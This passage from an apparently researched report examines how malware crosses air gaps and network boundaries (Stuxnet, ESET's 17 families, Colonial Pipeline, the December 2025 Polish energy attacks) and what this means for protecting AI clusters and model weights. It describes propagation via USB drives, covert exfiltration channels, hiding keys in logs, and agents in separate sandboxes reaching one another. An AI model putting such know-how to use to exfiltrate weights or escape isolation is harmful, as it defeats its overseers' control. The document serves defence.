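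Removable media are more relevant to isolated machines. The 0.24 per cent figure is the share of computers in a single quarter, and the risk to a whole plant over a year can be much higher. If a plant has 100 computers, each with a 0.24 per cent chance every quarter of meeting malware on a USB stick, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is about 62 per cent. Real infections cluster at careless sites, so the true chance is lower at most plants and higher at a few. The quarterly rate also varies by region. One quarterly Securelist report gives 0.05 per cent for Australia and New Zealand and 1.43 per cent for Africa.

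Kaspersky sells the software that blocks the malware and recommends it in the announcement of the results, so it has an interest in alarming figures, though that doesn't make its counts wrong. The sample includes only its customers, who may differ from other operators. According to a footnote in its report for the third quarter of 2024, reposted on Poliverso, its American data end on 29 September of that year, so the current figures probably reveal little about plants in the United States. Fully air-gapped computers are probably scarce in the sample too, because they can't send their results to Kaspersky over a network. The counts also exclude any malware that the software failed to recognise.

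A 2026 survey of operators by the SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security staff, covers some of what Kaspersky's count leaves out. It asked about AI-related threats to industrial systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as an entry point for attacks, up from 33 per cent in 2025. The share naming supply-chain compromise rose from 21 to 30 per cent, and the share naming removable media, which includes engineers' laptops and media supplied by vendors, rose from 15 to 24 per cent. In the same year, security for such devices fell from fourth to seventh among respondents' budget priorities.

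Removable media seem far more important in this survey than in Kaspersky's data, but the two measure different things. Kaspersky counts computers over three months, while SANS asks people who may each be answering for hundreds of computers. One infected USB stick is enough for a plant's security manager to name removable media as a source of attacks, so the SANS figures don't show that a quarter of all attacks arrive that way. Help Net Security also doesn't report how many people answered the survey.

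SANS also runs a broader annual survey of industrial security, which 696 practitioners answered in 2026. Of these, 34 per cent reported an incident in the past year, up from 22 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect a change in who answered, since the SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) had only 330 respondents. Both editions had commercial sponsors. People who answer a security survey are likely to be more interested in security than most operators, and they can report only the incidents they noticed.

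The SANS figures don't distinguish targeted attacks from worms that reached a plant by chance, but they do support the NRC's concern about connections to office networks. In an earlier SANS survey, described in CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat*, 58 per cent of industrial breaches involved a compromise of ordinary business IT. Slammer also reached Davis-Besse through the corporate network.

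### What carries over to AI clusters

Most of this malware could not run on the machines that train AI models, because Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all attacked Windows and AI clusters mostly run Linux. An industrial computer may also stay in service for decades, and its owner often can't update it without stopping production or losing the manufacturer's support. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders, and 42 per cent named legacy equipment that cannot be patched as their biggest cybersecurity risk (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026).

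An AI developer can usually reinstall a server's software from a fresh copy while another machine takes over its work, so it would have little excuse for leaving a known flaw open for six months, as FirstEnergy did. It may reasonably delay ordinary updates for a few days to avoid malicious ones. But software that changes every day gives malware more chances to get in. RWE's display system apparently needed few new files, so checking each one was practical. That would be much harder on a research cluster, which may install thousands of packages in a week.

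Almost the same network mistakes can happen in AI clusters. A supplier's maintenance line into a cluster can bypass the firewall, as the consultant's T1 line did, and the cluster's operators may not know it exists. New servers arrive with software already installed, as TSMC's tool did, and staff under pressure to start using expensive processors have a reason to skip the scan. Clusters also consist of many nearly identical machines that communicate constantly, so a worm that can infect one can probably infect the rest. Such worms already exist for Linux clusters, as the Ray campaign of 2025 showed.

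Data centres also contain industrial equipment, including the building-automation systems that control their cooling. In the third quarter of 2026, Kaspersky's software blocked malicious objects on 23.36 per cent of building-automation computers. A laboratory that had patched every server could still have to stop a training run if a worm disabled an old Windows computer that controls the chillers. The cooling controls therefore need their own network, with no route to the machines that hold the weights.

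Slammer, NotPetya and the virus at TSMC stopped work, but there is no sign that any of them stole the victim's secrets. Common malware that does steal tends to look for passwords and small files, and would not normally copy terabytes of model weights. An accidental infection is therefore more likely to interrupt an AI developer's computing for several days than to result in the theft of its weights, unless the malware collects a password that someone can later use to steal them.

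## Stuxnet and the malware built to cross air gaps

Stuxnet was a worm that altered the programs controlling industrial machinery. Its target was the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium. Its makers designed it to reach isolated computers on USB sticks, which is probably how Conficker reached those at Gundremmingen by chance. Analysts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. The worm infected about 100,000 computers, few of which can have been involved in enrichment.

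### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Industrial controllers are small computers that run motors, valves and other equipment. Engineers program them from Windows computers, which at a sensitive plant often have no network connection. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a report by the security company Symantec (updated February 2011), explains how Stuxnet could reach such a computer. The worm copied itself onto USB drives, spread across local networks through flaws in Windows, and hid in the project files that engineers open when they program a controller. The attackers couldn't count on contacting the target computer over the internet, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. Blocking outbound traffic would therefore not have prevented the damage.

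Symantec could reconstruct part of Stuxnet's route because each copy kept a record of the computers it had infected. The company collected 3,280 different samples, which recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody apparently put the same infected USB stick into three computers on the same day.

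Symantec didn't name the five facilities. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* suggests that the attackers may have had no direct access to the enrichment plant, and infected these related facilities hoping the worm would spread from there. A contractor who worked at both the plant and one of the facilities could have carried it in without knowing. This is the most likely route for the 2009 and 2010 versions, but nobody has published infection records from Natanz, and Symantec calls its account of the entry speculation.

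Journalists have given conflicting accounts of who carried the worm inside. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence got an early version into the plant, either with his own USB stick or by infecting a colleague's computer. In 2024 Modderkolk's newspaper, de Volkskrant, reported that the man was a Dutch engineer. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and no government has confirmed either.

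The technical evidence is at least compatible with help from an insider. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, an earlier version of the worm spread only through engineering project files, on removable drives or in files that people shared, for example by email. A worm that spreads so narrowly needs a starting point close to its target, but whoever provided one may have done so unknowingly.

### Infections outside the target

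In July 2010 Symantec began monitoring traffic to the servers the attackers used to control Stuxnet. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries. The true number was higher, because isolated computers couldn't contact the servers and so weren't counted. New infections in Iran also stopped appearing in the data on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers.

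Stuxnet got this far even though its makers had limited its spread. It moved only across local networks and on files and drives that people carried or shared, and the copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. The 12,000 infections that Symantec reconstructed involved 1,800 domain names, which organisations use to label their networks. Symantec concludes that the worm left the original five organisations through the partners they worked with. It reached companies around the world through the same kind of business contact that probably brought it to Natanz.

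David Sanger gave a different explanation in The New York Times in 2012. His sources said a programming error had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz, and that it escaped when he later connected that computer to the internet. Symantec's records fit this account poorly unless Natanz was one of the five organisations. But they cover only the samples that security companies had collected, so they can't rule out a separate escape.

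The version that the attackers released at a single organisation in March 2010 accounts for 69 per cent of the reconstructed infections. A few weeks later they released an almost identical version at the same organisation and two others, but it spread much less. Symantec suggests that in March the attackers may have happened to infect a department with weaker security, though it acknowledges that the sample could be skewed.

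Most of the accidental victims probably suffered little beyond the work of removing the worm. Stuxnet altered a controller only if it found a particular arrangement of equipment, including at least 33 motor-speed drives from two manufacturers. NotPetya had no such condition, which is one reason it did so much more damage to bystanders.

### ESET's comparison of 17 families

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every malware family it knew of that attacks air-gapped networks. It found 17, covering about 15 years. It counted only families with "an offline, covert communication mechanism between an air-gapped system and the attacker", whether that mechanism only carried data out or also brought commands in. This definition excludes malware such as Conficker, which cannot report back from an isolated machine.

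With most of the families, the attackers first infect an internet-connected office computer, for example by email. When somebody plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. When that person then uses the drive in an isolated computer, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. After the drive returns to the office computer, the malware sends the files to the attackers. A few families have no component for an internet-connected computer, and with these somebody on site apparently had to prepare the drive and retrieve the data by hand.

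All 17 families attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun files, which tell Windows to start a program when somebody inserts a drive. In about half the families, data could only travel outwards, so the attackers could not send the malware new instructions. ESET found no confirmed use of radio, sound, light or any similar channel. It mentions alleged sightings, but none that had been publicly documented and reviewed by others.

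ESET also describes espionage as the purpose of all 17, although it notes that at least one could carry out sabotage, presumably Stuxnet.

Two of the families show how such malware gets in. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a paper on air gaps and private data, includes Agent.btz, which infected a classified American military network. The infection started on a laptop attached to US Central Command's network, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. The other family, USBferry, belongs to a spying group called Tropic Trooper. Trend Micro observed the group moving from a military hospital to that military's physically isolated network. The hospital was probably easier to break into than the isolated network, and the same may have been true of the five organisations in the Stuxnet attack.

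### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

Newer cases mostly repeat this pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that built two toolsets for air-gapped systems within five years. The group used one at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other at a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024.

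At the embassy, the attack depended on staff carrying a USB drive between isolated and connected computers. Someone using an isolated computer clicked on a program on the drive disguised as a folder. The program installed itself and wrote a description of the computer onto the drive. When the drive was plugged back into a connected computer, malware there sent the description to the attackers and saved the programs they sent in return to the drive. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, those programs ran without another click. One mistaken click therefore gave the attackers continuing control, but they had to wait for someone to carry the drive between computers each time they sent programs or received information.

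ESET inferred some of these steps. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspies Target Air-Gapped Systems at European Government Organization* reports that ESET saw the program running on a connected computer, where it sent files from the drive to the attackers. ESET believes another component had copied those files to the drive from the isolated computer. In the European case, the attackers used some infected computers to collect files, some to distribute programs to neighbouring computers and others to send data out. An organisation that allowed USB drives on only one machine could still have lost files from its other machines.

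In December 2025 the American security company Zscaler found another toolset, which it attributes to a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, calls the campaign Ruby Jumper. The malware hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so that the next person who opens one infects their computer. Another component carries commands and stolen data across the air gap in both directions. The malware on the internet-connected computer gets its instructions through commercial cloud storage.

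Ruby Jumper matches ESET's findings in every respect, again involving Windows, USB drives and shortcut files. But Park doesn't identify any air-gapped network that it entered. One file the malware needs to infect a new computer was also empty when first installed, and Park thinks the attackers fill it in later. The case is good evidence of the group's intent but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

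### Which attacks are missing from the record

ESET's products, like Kaspersky's, can't report back from air-gapped computers. ESET acknowledges this limitation and notes that several of the 17 malware families had operated for many years before anyone exposed them. It knows of three of them only from Vault 7, a set of leaked documents about the CIA's hacking tools, and has never found a copy of those three in use. Since ESET would have missed them without the leak, there are probably other families that nobody has leaked or discovered.

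Trends are hard to judge because researchers may not find a malware family until long after its first use. SecurityWeek took the discovery of four new families in 2020 as proof that attackers were becoming more interested in isolated systems, but better detection may explain it equally well.

The blind spot also affects the finding about radio, sound and light. Malware that relies on USB drives keeps returning to connected computers, where antivirus software can catch it. Malware that sent its data out by radio would return less often, so researchers would have fewer chances to find a copy. One practical reason to believe ESET's finding anyway is that an attacker who has got a USB drive into the room can usually use the same drive to take out far more data than radio, sound or light could carry.

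A larger problem is that ESET's list leaves out failed attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how often air gaps work. ESET says that an air-gapped network takes much more effort to breach than a connected one, and that only well-resourced groups, typically state-sponsored, have built tools for it. Seventeen malware families in 15 years is very few compared with ordinary malware. This suggests that air gaps keep out most criminals, although there are also far fewer air-gapped networks to attack.

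All 17 families attacked Windows, probably because that was what the victims used, but isolated Linux systems can also be vulnerable. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes a spying group that broke into internet-facing systems, moved from there into networks with no direct internet connection, and stayed for up to ten years. SecurityBrief UK reports that the affected servers ran several versions of Linux and that most had no internet access. The lack of access also made the cleanup harder, because staff couldn't download clean replacements for the altered software.

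Those networks were segmented, not air-gapped, so the case would not qualify for ESET's list. But a research cluster that people describe as isolated is probably more like those networks than like an embassy's offline PC.

### Radio, sound and light

Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University has demonstrated many ways for an isolated computer to leak data without a cable or a drive. In slides from 2018, Guri sorts them into acoustic, electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical and thermal channels. He assumes that the attacker already has malware inside the isolated network, so the channel only has to get data out. Schneier mentions in a post on Guri's work that the receiving device has to be nearby. In *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, Ahmed (2026) reports a newer channel that uses the power controls of USB ports. It also works only on a computer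 that the attacker has already compromised.

The speeds vary enormously. In *Fansmitter* (2016), Guri and colleagues used the noise of a computer's fans to send up to 900 bits an hour. In *LED-it-GO* (2017), the group reached up to 4,000 bits a second with the small light that shows disk activity. At those rates, simple arithmetic gives these times:

| Data to send | At 900 bits an hour | At 4,000 bits a second |
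|---|---|---|
| An encryption key of 256 bits | 17 minutes | less than 0.1 seconds |
| A document of 1 megabyte | about 1 year | 33 minutes |
| Model weights of 1 terabyte | about 1 million years | 63 years |

Even a channel a thousand times faster than the disk light would need 23 days of uninterrupted transmission to send a terabyte. A portable drive that writes 400 megabytes a second could store a terabyte in about 42 minutes, and someone could then carry it out. Removable media are therefore a much more serious risk to the weights themselves than covert channels are. The danger from a slow channel is that it could leak a password or a key, since a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

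ESET's finding covers only malware, but spies can also listen to the signals that equipment gives off. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* describes how a researcher at Bell Labs noticed in 1943 that an American cipher machine emitted a burst of radio energy each time it scrambled a letter. Bell's engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three quarters of its messages within hours, without tampering with the machine. American intelligence agencies still build secure rooms to prevent such leaks, and proposed rules for facilities that hold model weights also include shielding.

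### The dropped-drive experiment

For an attacker without a helper on site, the simplest approach to getting a USB drive into an isolated computer is to leave one lying around. Matthew Tischer and colleagues tested whether people would use such drives in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), leaving 297 of them around the campus of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Some were plain, some had keys attached, and others had labels suggesting confidential material or exam solutions. The files on them contained no malware but contacted the researchers' server when opened.

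People picked up about 98 per cent of the drives and opened at least one file on 45 per cent. The first drive was in use within six minutes. The researchers couldn't detect a drive that somebody had plugged in without opening a file, so they put the success rate between 45 and 98 per cent. The upper figure assumes that everyone who picked up a drive plugged it in, which is unlikely. Most finders who answered a survey said they had wanted to return the drive to its owner.

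Students on one campus may behave very differently from trained staff at a guarded site, and the experiment didn't involve air-gapped computers. Opening a file also doesn't necessarily infect a computer. But an attacker needs only one success. If training cut the rate to 5 per cent, and each finder acted independently, ten dropped drives would still give about a 40 per cent chance that somebody opened a file.

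Training people to distrust unfamiliar drives would also not stop most of the attacks on ESET's list. The malware families that have a component on an internet-connected computer infect drives that employees already own and use for work.

### Controls on removable media

Removing or disabling USB ports is the strongest measure ESET recommends. An organisation that can't do without them should leave working ports only on the machines that need them. This makes it much harder to infect a machine from a drive or copy the weights onto one. But Stuxnet and GoldenJackal's tools could spread across a local network from one infected machine, so the few computers that still accept drives need to be separated from the others.

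ESET also advises configuring Windows to block programs from running directly from a removable drive. That would probably have stopped the false folder at the embassy, but it would not have been enough against Stuxnet, which exploited flaws in Windows and also hid in project files that engineers had good reason to open. Isolated machines also need security patches, since Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before ESET's comparison.

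Scanning drives works well against old malware of the kind found at Gundremmingen, but poorly against new malware. Stuxnet was infecting computers by June 2009, but in Symantec's timeline no security company reported it until June 2010. During that year, an operator who scanned every drive might still have let it in. Checking digital signatures would not have been a reliable defense either, because the attackers had signed parts of the worm with certificates stolen from two hardware companies.

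A controlled transfer station combines several of these measures. Staff bring every outside drive to one computer that belongs to neither network. That computer scans the files, accepts only the expected types, and copies them to a clean drive that never leaves the isolated side. The station will be exposed to more malware than any other machine in the building, so it should run a different operating system from the computers it protects, and administrators should reinstall it often. Trend Micro says that some military and government organisations already check USB drives on a quarantined machine, and that Tropic Trooper responded by attacking less protected organisations connected to them. Drives from contractors and partners must therefore go through the station too.

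One-way transfer lets files into an isolated network without carrying data back out. An organisation can use a data diode, or disks that it destroys or keeps inside afterwards. This would have prevented GoldenJackal's attackers from receiving the description of the isolated computer or any stolen files. Stuxnet would still have worked, because it needed nothing from outside once it had arrived.

Testers need a second station, used only for outgoing files, to export evaluation results. They could limit it to short text files and have someone read each one. A size limit of a few megabytes would prevent anyone from removing a terabyte of weights in one piece, but a 256-bit key hidden in a report could still get through.

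## Energy companies where network separation held, and where it failed

ESET's list covers only malware built to cross an air gap. India's state nuclear operator, NPCIL, said in 2019 that malware had infected a computer on the office network of its Kudankulam plant but had not reached the reactor controls. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, also found no sign that the criminals who attacked its office network in 2021 had reached its pipeline controls, but its fuel still stopped flowing for five days. In Poland, attackers reached the controls at more than 30 energy sites in one day in December 2025.

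### Kudankulam's infected office computer

On 28 October 2019 Pukhraj Singh, an Indian security expert, wrote on Twitter that intruders had "domain controller-level access" at Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant. A domain controller is the server that manages logins on a Windows network. The plant called Singh's claim false the next day and said that an attack on the control system "is not possible" (Domain-b, 2019).

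One day later, NPCIL admitted that it had found malware after all. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, had notified it on 4 September. BloombergQuint's *Kudankulam Cyber Attack Did Happen, Says NPCIL A Day After Denial* notes that this date fits Singh's claim to have warned a national security official on 3 September. According to POWER's *Malware Discovered at Nuclear Plant in India*, researchers identified the malware as Dtrack, which gives an intruder hidden access to a computer, and attribute it to a North Korean hacking group.

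People outside NPCIL confirmed the infection, but the evidence for the separation comes from official statements. Specialists from the Department of Atomic Energy, to which NPCIL belongs, concluded that the infected computer was on an internet-connected administrative network and that the plant's systems were unaffected. A minister then told parliament that the control system has no connection to the internet, the intranet or the administrative network. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kudankulam cyberattack posed no real threat* reports that CERT-In also investigated. CERT-In is the nearest thing to an outside check, but it is also a government body, and the official statements give conclusions without network diagrams or traffic records that an outsider could examine.

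Reports differ on NPCIL's wording. Rediff (2019) quotes NPCIL as saying that the administrative network "is isolated" from the critical one. Domain-b paraphrases this as "has since been isolated", which would mean that the two were connected when the malware arrived. Rediff's direct quotation is probably more reliable, but the wording of a press release is weak evidence that the networks were already separate.

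Singh and NPCIL could both be largely right. An intruder could have controlled logins on the office network without reaching the reactors' control systems. The reactors kept running, which is some evidence for NPCIL, but spyware that only copied files would not have stopped them. Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019) reports that on 4 November the plant described its critical systems as "air-gapped and impossible to hack". That claim was too strong, because Stuxnet had already shown that air-gapped systems can be hacked.

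### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped its own pipeline

Colonial Pipeline transports about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office system from a group called DarkSide, which had encrypted the company's business computers. The control centre's supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

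In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the company's chief executive defended that decision before Congress, saying that staff wanted to keep the malware from spreading to the network that controls the pipeline, if it had not already spread there. The attackers appeared to have come in through an old remote-access profile that nobody was meant to be using. The profile required a password but no second proof of identity, and Colonial's penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, had missed it.

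A month later, Blount testified that Mandiant, the security company Colonial had hired, had found no evidence of intruders in the control network (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, hearing published 2022). CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI had seen no sign of any either. But this is only weak evidence that the barrier was strong. Colonial told the agencies that it had disconnected some control systems in response to the attack, so those systems had been connected to something until then. Blount also said that DarkSide doesn't typically go after control systems, so it is quite possible that nobody tried to cross the barrier.

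The company shut down the pipeline anyway, partly because nobody could tell that morning whether the barrier had held. Blount told the senators that even a "one percent chance" that the control network was compromised justified the shutdown, and that the company probably didn't know for days whether it was. Staff can't rely on a barrier in an emergency unless they can check it quickly, even if it is working.

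Colonial also needed its business computers to move fuel. It spent the first week restoring the office systems needed for a safe restart. Staff ran some short sections by hand, but the operations team judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. Many of the people who knew how to run it by hand had retired.

Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million the day after the attack. The decryption key it received worked imperfectly. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May. By then, drivers had fought in queues and filled bags with petrol. In early June the company was still restoring seven finance systems.

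An AI developer could face the same problem. If researchers log in to an isolated cluster through the company's ordinary login system, ransomware on that system would lock them out even if it never entered the cluster. To keep the cluster running, the developer would need a separate login system inside the boundary and independent records of what had crossed it.

### Thirty wind and solar sites in Poland

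The attacks of 29 December 2025 were meant only to destroy. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, calls them the first of that kind against the country's energy sector. CERT Polska's first account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026), covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that produces heat and electricity. The attackers also hit a manufacturing company whose firewall configuration had been stolen and posted online, apparently because it was an easy target.

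At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. Every substation had a FortiGate, a commercial device that served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote maintenance. Its remote-access service was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Some of the devices had also had serious known flaws, in some cases for long periods. Operators in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several substations. The attackers later reset the devices, which destroyed much of the evidence of how they got in.

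Many of the substations had segmented networks, but this didn't help, because the FortiGate firewall also enforced the segmentation. Once the attackers had administrator rights on it, they could use an account with access to every segment or change the rules.

Behind the firewall, much of the equipment still had its default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupt software onto some controllers, deleted the files on others, and in two cases disabled relays that protect the substation from electrical faults. They reset the devices that link older equipment to the network and gave them unreachable addresses to slow repairs. Some of the controllers could have checked the digital signature on new software, but nobody had switched the check on. The attackers also wiped operators' display computers that had a default password, but failed to wipe those with a different password because they could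 not guess it.

The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. A senior minister, however, said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That figure is close to the number of heat customers at the large plant, so he may have had the plant in mind, and CERT Polska's assessment is the better guide to the wind and solar farms.

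Network separation didn't protect the large plant. The attackers entered through another FortiGate that didn't require a second login factor and took over the Windows domain. They then sent a file-destroying program to computers across the network. Security software that watched for changes to decoy files halted the program on more than 100 machines where it had already started. CERT Polska found signs of intruders at the plant going back to March, though it couldn't fully confirm that they were the same people.

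### A heat plant reached through a private mobile network

That day the attackers also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, without going through its firewall. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about seven in the morning. Operators restarted them quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Investigators took more than three months to establish what had happened. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes their findings.

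The route was a private APN, a mobile data network that admits only SIM cards its owner has approved. The regional grid company used one to communicate with power sites, and the industry considered such networks securely isolated. At one wind farm, the attackers moved from the hijacked firewall to the mobile router that connected the site to this network. As a precaution, the grid company had required control messages to pass between the router and the substation's controller over a serial cable, using a simple industrial protocol, and the farm complied. But the company had set no requirement for the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach through an ordinary network cable.

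The attackers could reach other devices on the private network from the router because the network was configured to let any device connect to any other. On 18 December they began scanning it. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had the factory password on its administrator account. The controller was also connected to the plant's industrial network. They explored for about another week before attacking.

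The wind farm and the heat plant shared this mobile network but had no other direct relationship. OpenAI's package server had a similar weakness. It was supposed to give each sandbox its packages, but it also let agents in separate sandboxes contact one another. In both cases, the client machines had no need to communicate with each other. CERT Polska advises operators to block traffic between devices on a private APN, and to treat a network they can't inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet. Its surveys found the same configuration at many Polish companies, and it believes the problem is widespread abroad.

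### The American rule for nuclear plants

The NRC's recommendations after the Davis-Besse infection were optional, but American nuclear plants must now follow a federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.54. It requires "high assurance" that a plant's computers and networks are adequately protected against cyber attacks. The NRC's inspection procedure applies the rule to systems that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness.

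The rule specifies the required result and lets operators choose how to achieve it. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one approach that the NRC staff accept. The NRC issued a revised version, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 2023.

The guide's model network has five security levels, from level 0, which is open to the public, to level 4, which holds the systems that matter most for safety and security. This is the reverse of the Purdue model's numbering. Data may travel from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not in the other direction. A one-way gateway can enforce this physically. A common design puts a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the office end, so the office end cannot transmit.

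This takes some work to set up, because most network programs expect a reply to what they send. Software on the plant's side therefore collects the readings and acknowledges them itself. Software on the office side assembles a copy of the data, which engineers and managers can query without contacting the plant. The sending side can't detect whether a message arrived, so designers often have it send extra copies or error-correcting data. Such a gateway between FirstEnergy's corporate network and Davis-Besse would have stopped the Slammer worm, whichever port it used.

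The gateway does not control the laptops and USB drives that technicians carry in. The guide recommends authorising and monitoring each of these devices, securing it to the standard of the equipment it will be connected to, and using it at only one level. Old viruses may have entered Gundremmingen on a USB stick used in both the office and the control room, a practice this advice would rule out.

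The public evidence on compliance is mixed and rather thin. In 2019, the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency, found that the inspection programme had no performance measures (*Audit of NRC’s Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants*). The OIG's June 2026 *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* concludes that the programme's guidance lacks clarity. The same audit reports that inspectors have completed two rounds of visits since 2022 and found "hundreds of performance deficiencies" at operating plants.

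The hundreds of deficiencies could include anything from an unapproved connection to an outdated document. The NRC has kept the details of its security findings from the public since 2004 so that attackers can't learn from them. The auditors also recommended that the agency check whether its inspectors judge similar problems consistently, and NRC OIG still lists that recommendation as open. The deficiencies show that operators often fall short of their obligations under a binding rule, but not how often anyone could have crossed from the office network to the reactor's controls.

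### Which outcomes become public

Attacks that a boundary stops rarely make the news, because the company may not notice them and has little reason to announce them if it does. A breach that stops a turbine is harder to hide. Suppose 100 intruders reach the boundary of an industrial network and it stops 90 of them. If eight of the ten failures become public but only two of the 90 successes do, a researcher who collects the published cases will see a failure rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. With different rates of publicity, the same ten cases could come from boundaries that stopped only half the intruders.

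At the smaller Polish heat plant, a different password on one controller might have kept the attackers out. The plant would then have had no stopped turbine to report, and the attempt would probably have remained unknown. Once inside the plant's network, the attackers tried on two days to log in to its firewall, without success. Outsiders learned of this only because other defences had failed and investigators later reconstructed the attack.

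Failures also go unrecorded, and the one at this plant nearly did. Maintenance was under way when the turbine stopped, so the plant assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. By then, staff had reset the damaged controllers to get the plant running, which deleted the controllers' logs, and the attackers had wrecked the device they came in through. The investigation succeeded partly because the wind farm's router ran old software that kept some records after a factory reset. An identical attack on a day without other attacks might have been recorded as a contractor's error, so an energy company that reports no breaches may have mistaken a few for errors.

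Companies also have a motive to say that their separation held. NPCIL had to reassure people who live near a reactor, and Colonial faced angry senators. They were not necessarily dishonest, but the evidence for their claims comes largely from the companies, their parent department or investigators they hired. In the Polish case, CERT Polska published detailed findings, and two equipment makers independently confirmed how the attackers had damaged their controllers. The evidence that isolation failed in Poland is much stronger than the evidence that it worked in India.

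The Kudankulam and Colonial incidents show, at most, that malware can take over an office network without reaching the controls. They can't show how often this happens or whether the separation was the reason. The better argument for one-way gateways is that an engineer can inspect them directly, without relying on incident reports. The engineer can confirm that the plant's side has nothing that could receive a signal, then look for other connections that bypass the gateway. Finding those connections is harder, as the consultant's line at Davis-Besse and the mobile router in Poland showed.

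### Why an AI cluster is harder to put behind a one-way gateway

A power plant suits this equipment because most of its network traffic is outgoing, such as the temperatures, pressures and output figures that its controllers send to people elsewhere. New software arrives rarely enough that staff can carry it in and check it, so the owner can give up incoming network traffic and still run the plant normally.

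An AI cluster has regular traffic in both directions. Researchers send in code and training data, sometimes many times a day, and need results back. If the cluster serves customers, it also has to receive their requests and send answers. A one-way gateway would block some of this traffic, whichever direction it allowed. A developer that needs both directions has to decide what may cross in each and check it with software that may itself have flaws.

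Some parts of a data centre do resemble a power plant. Cooling systems mostly report temperatures and faults, and servers produce security logs that people outside should be able to read even after an intruder has taken over the cluster. An operator could send both kinds of data out through a one-way gateway, but would still have to limit what goes into the logs, since an intruder could hide a stolen key in them. A training run is an intermediate case. If the developer loads all the code and data beforehand, the cluster can work for weeks with no incoming traffic, until a researcher needs to send in a bug fix.

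## How malicious code can reach an offline voting machine

A voting machine needs new files before every election so that it can show the right contests and candidates. Election offices usually keep their machines off the internet and carry these files over on memory cards or USB drives. Since 2006, security researchers have shown several times that malicious code could reach the machines the same way.

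### From the ballot design to the results

An election office designs its ballots on an election management system, typically a Windows PC running the voting-machine manufacturer's software. The system produces an election definition, a set of files that specifies what appears on the ballot. In Georgia, workers use USB sticks to copy the definition from the county's central computer to every voting machine before an election (Halderman, 2023). Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took part in all three examinations described below.

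The results come back in much the same way. The *Independent Technical Review* (2022) by MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, summarises Georgia's procedure. When voting ends, poll workers print three paper tapes of the totals from each ballot scanner, seal the scanners' memory cards and send them to the place where officials combine the results. Staff there inspect the cards for tampering and load their contents into the election management system.

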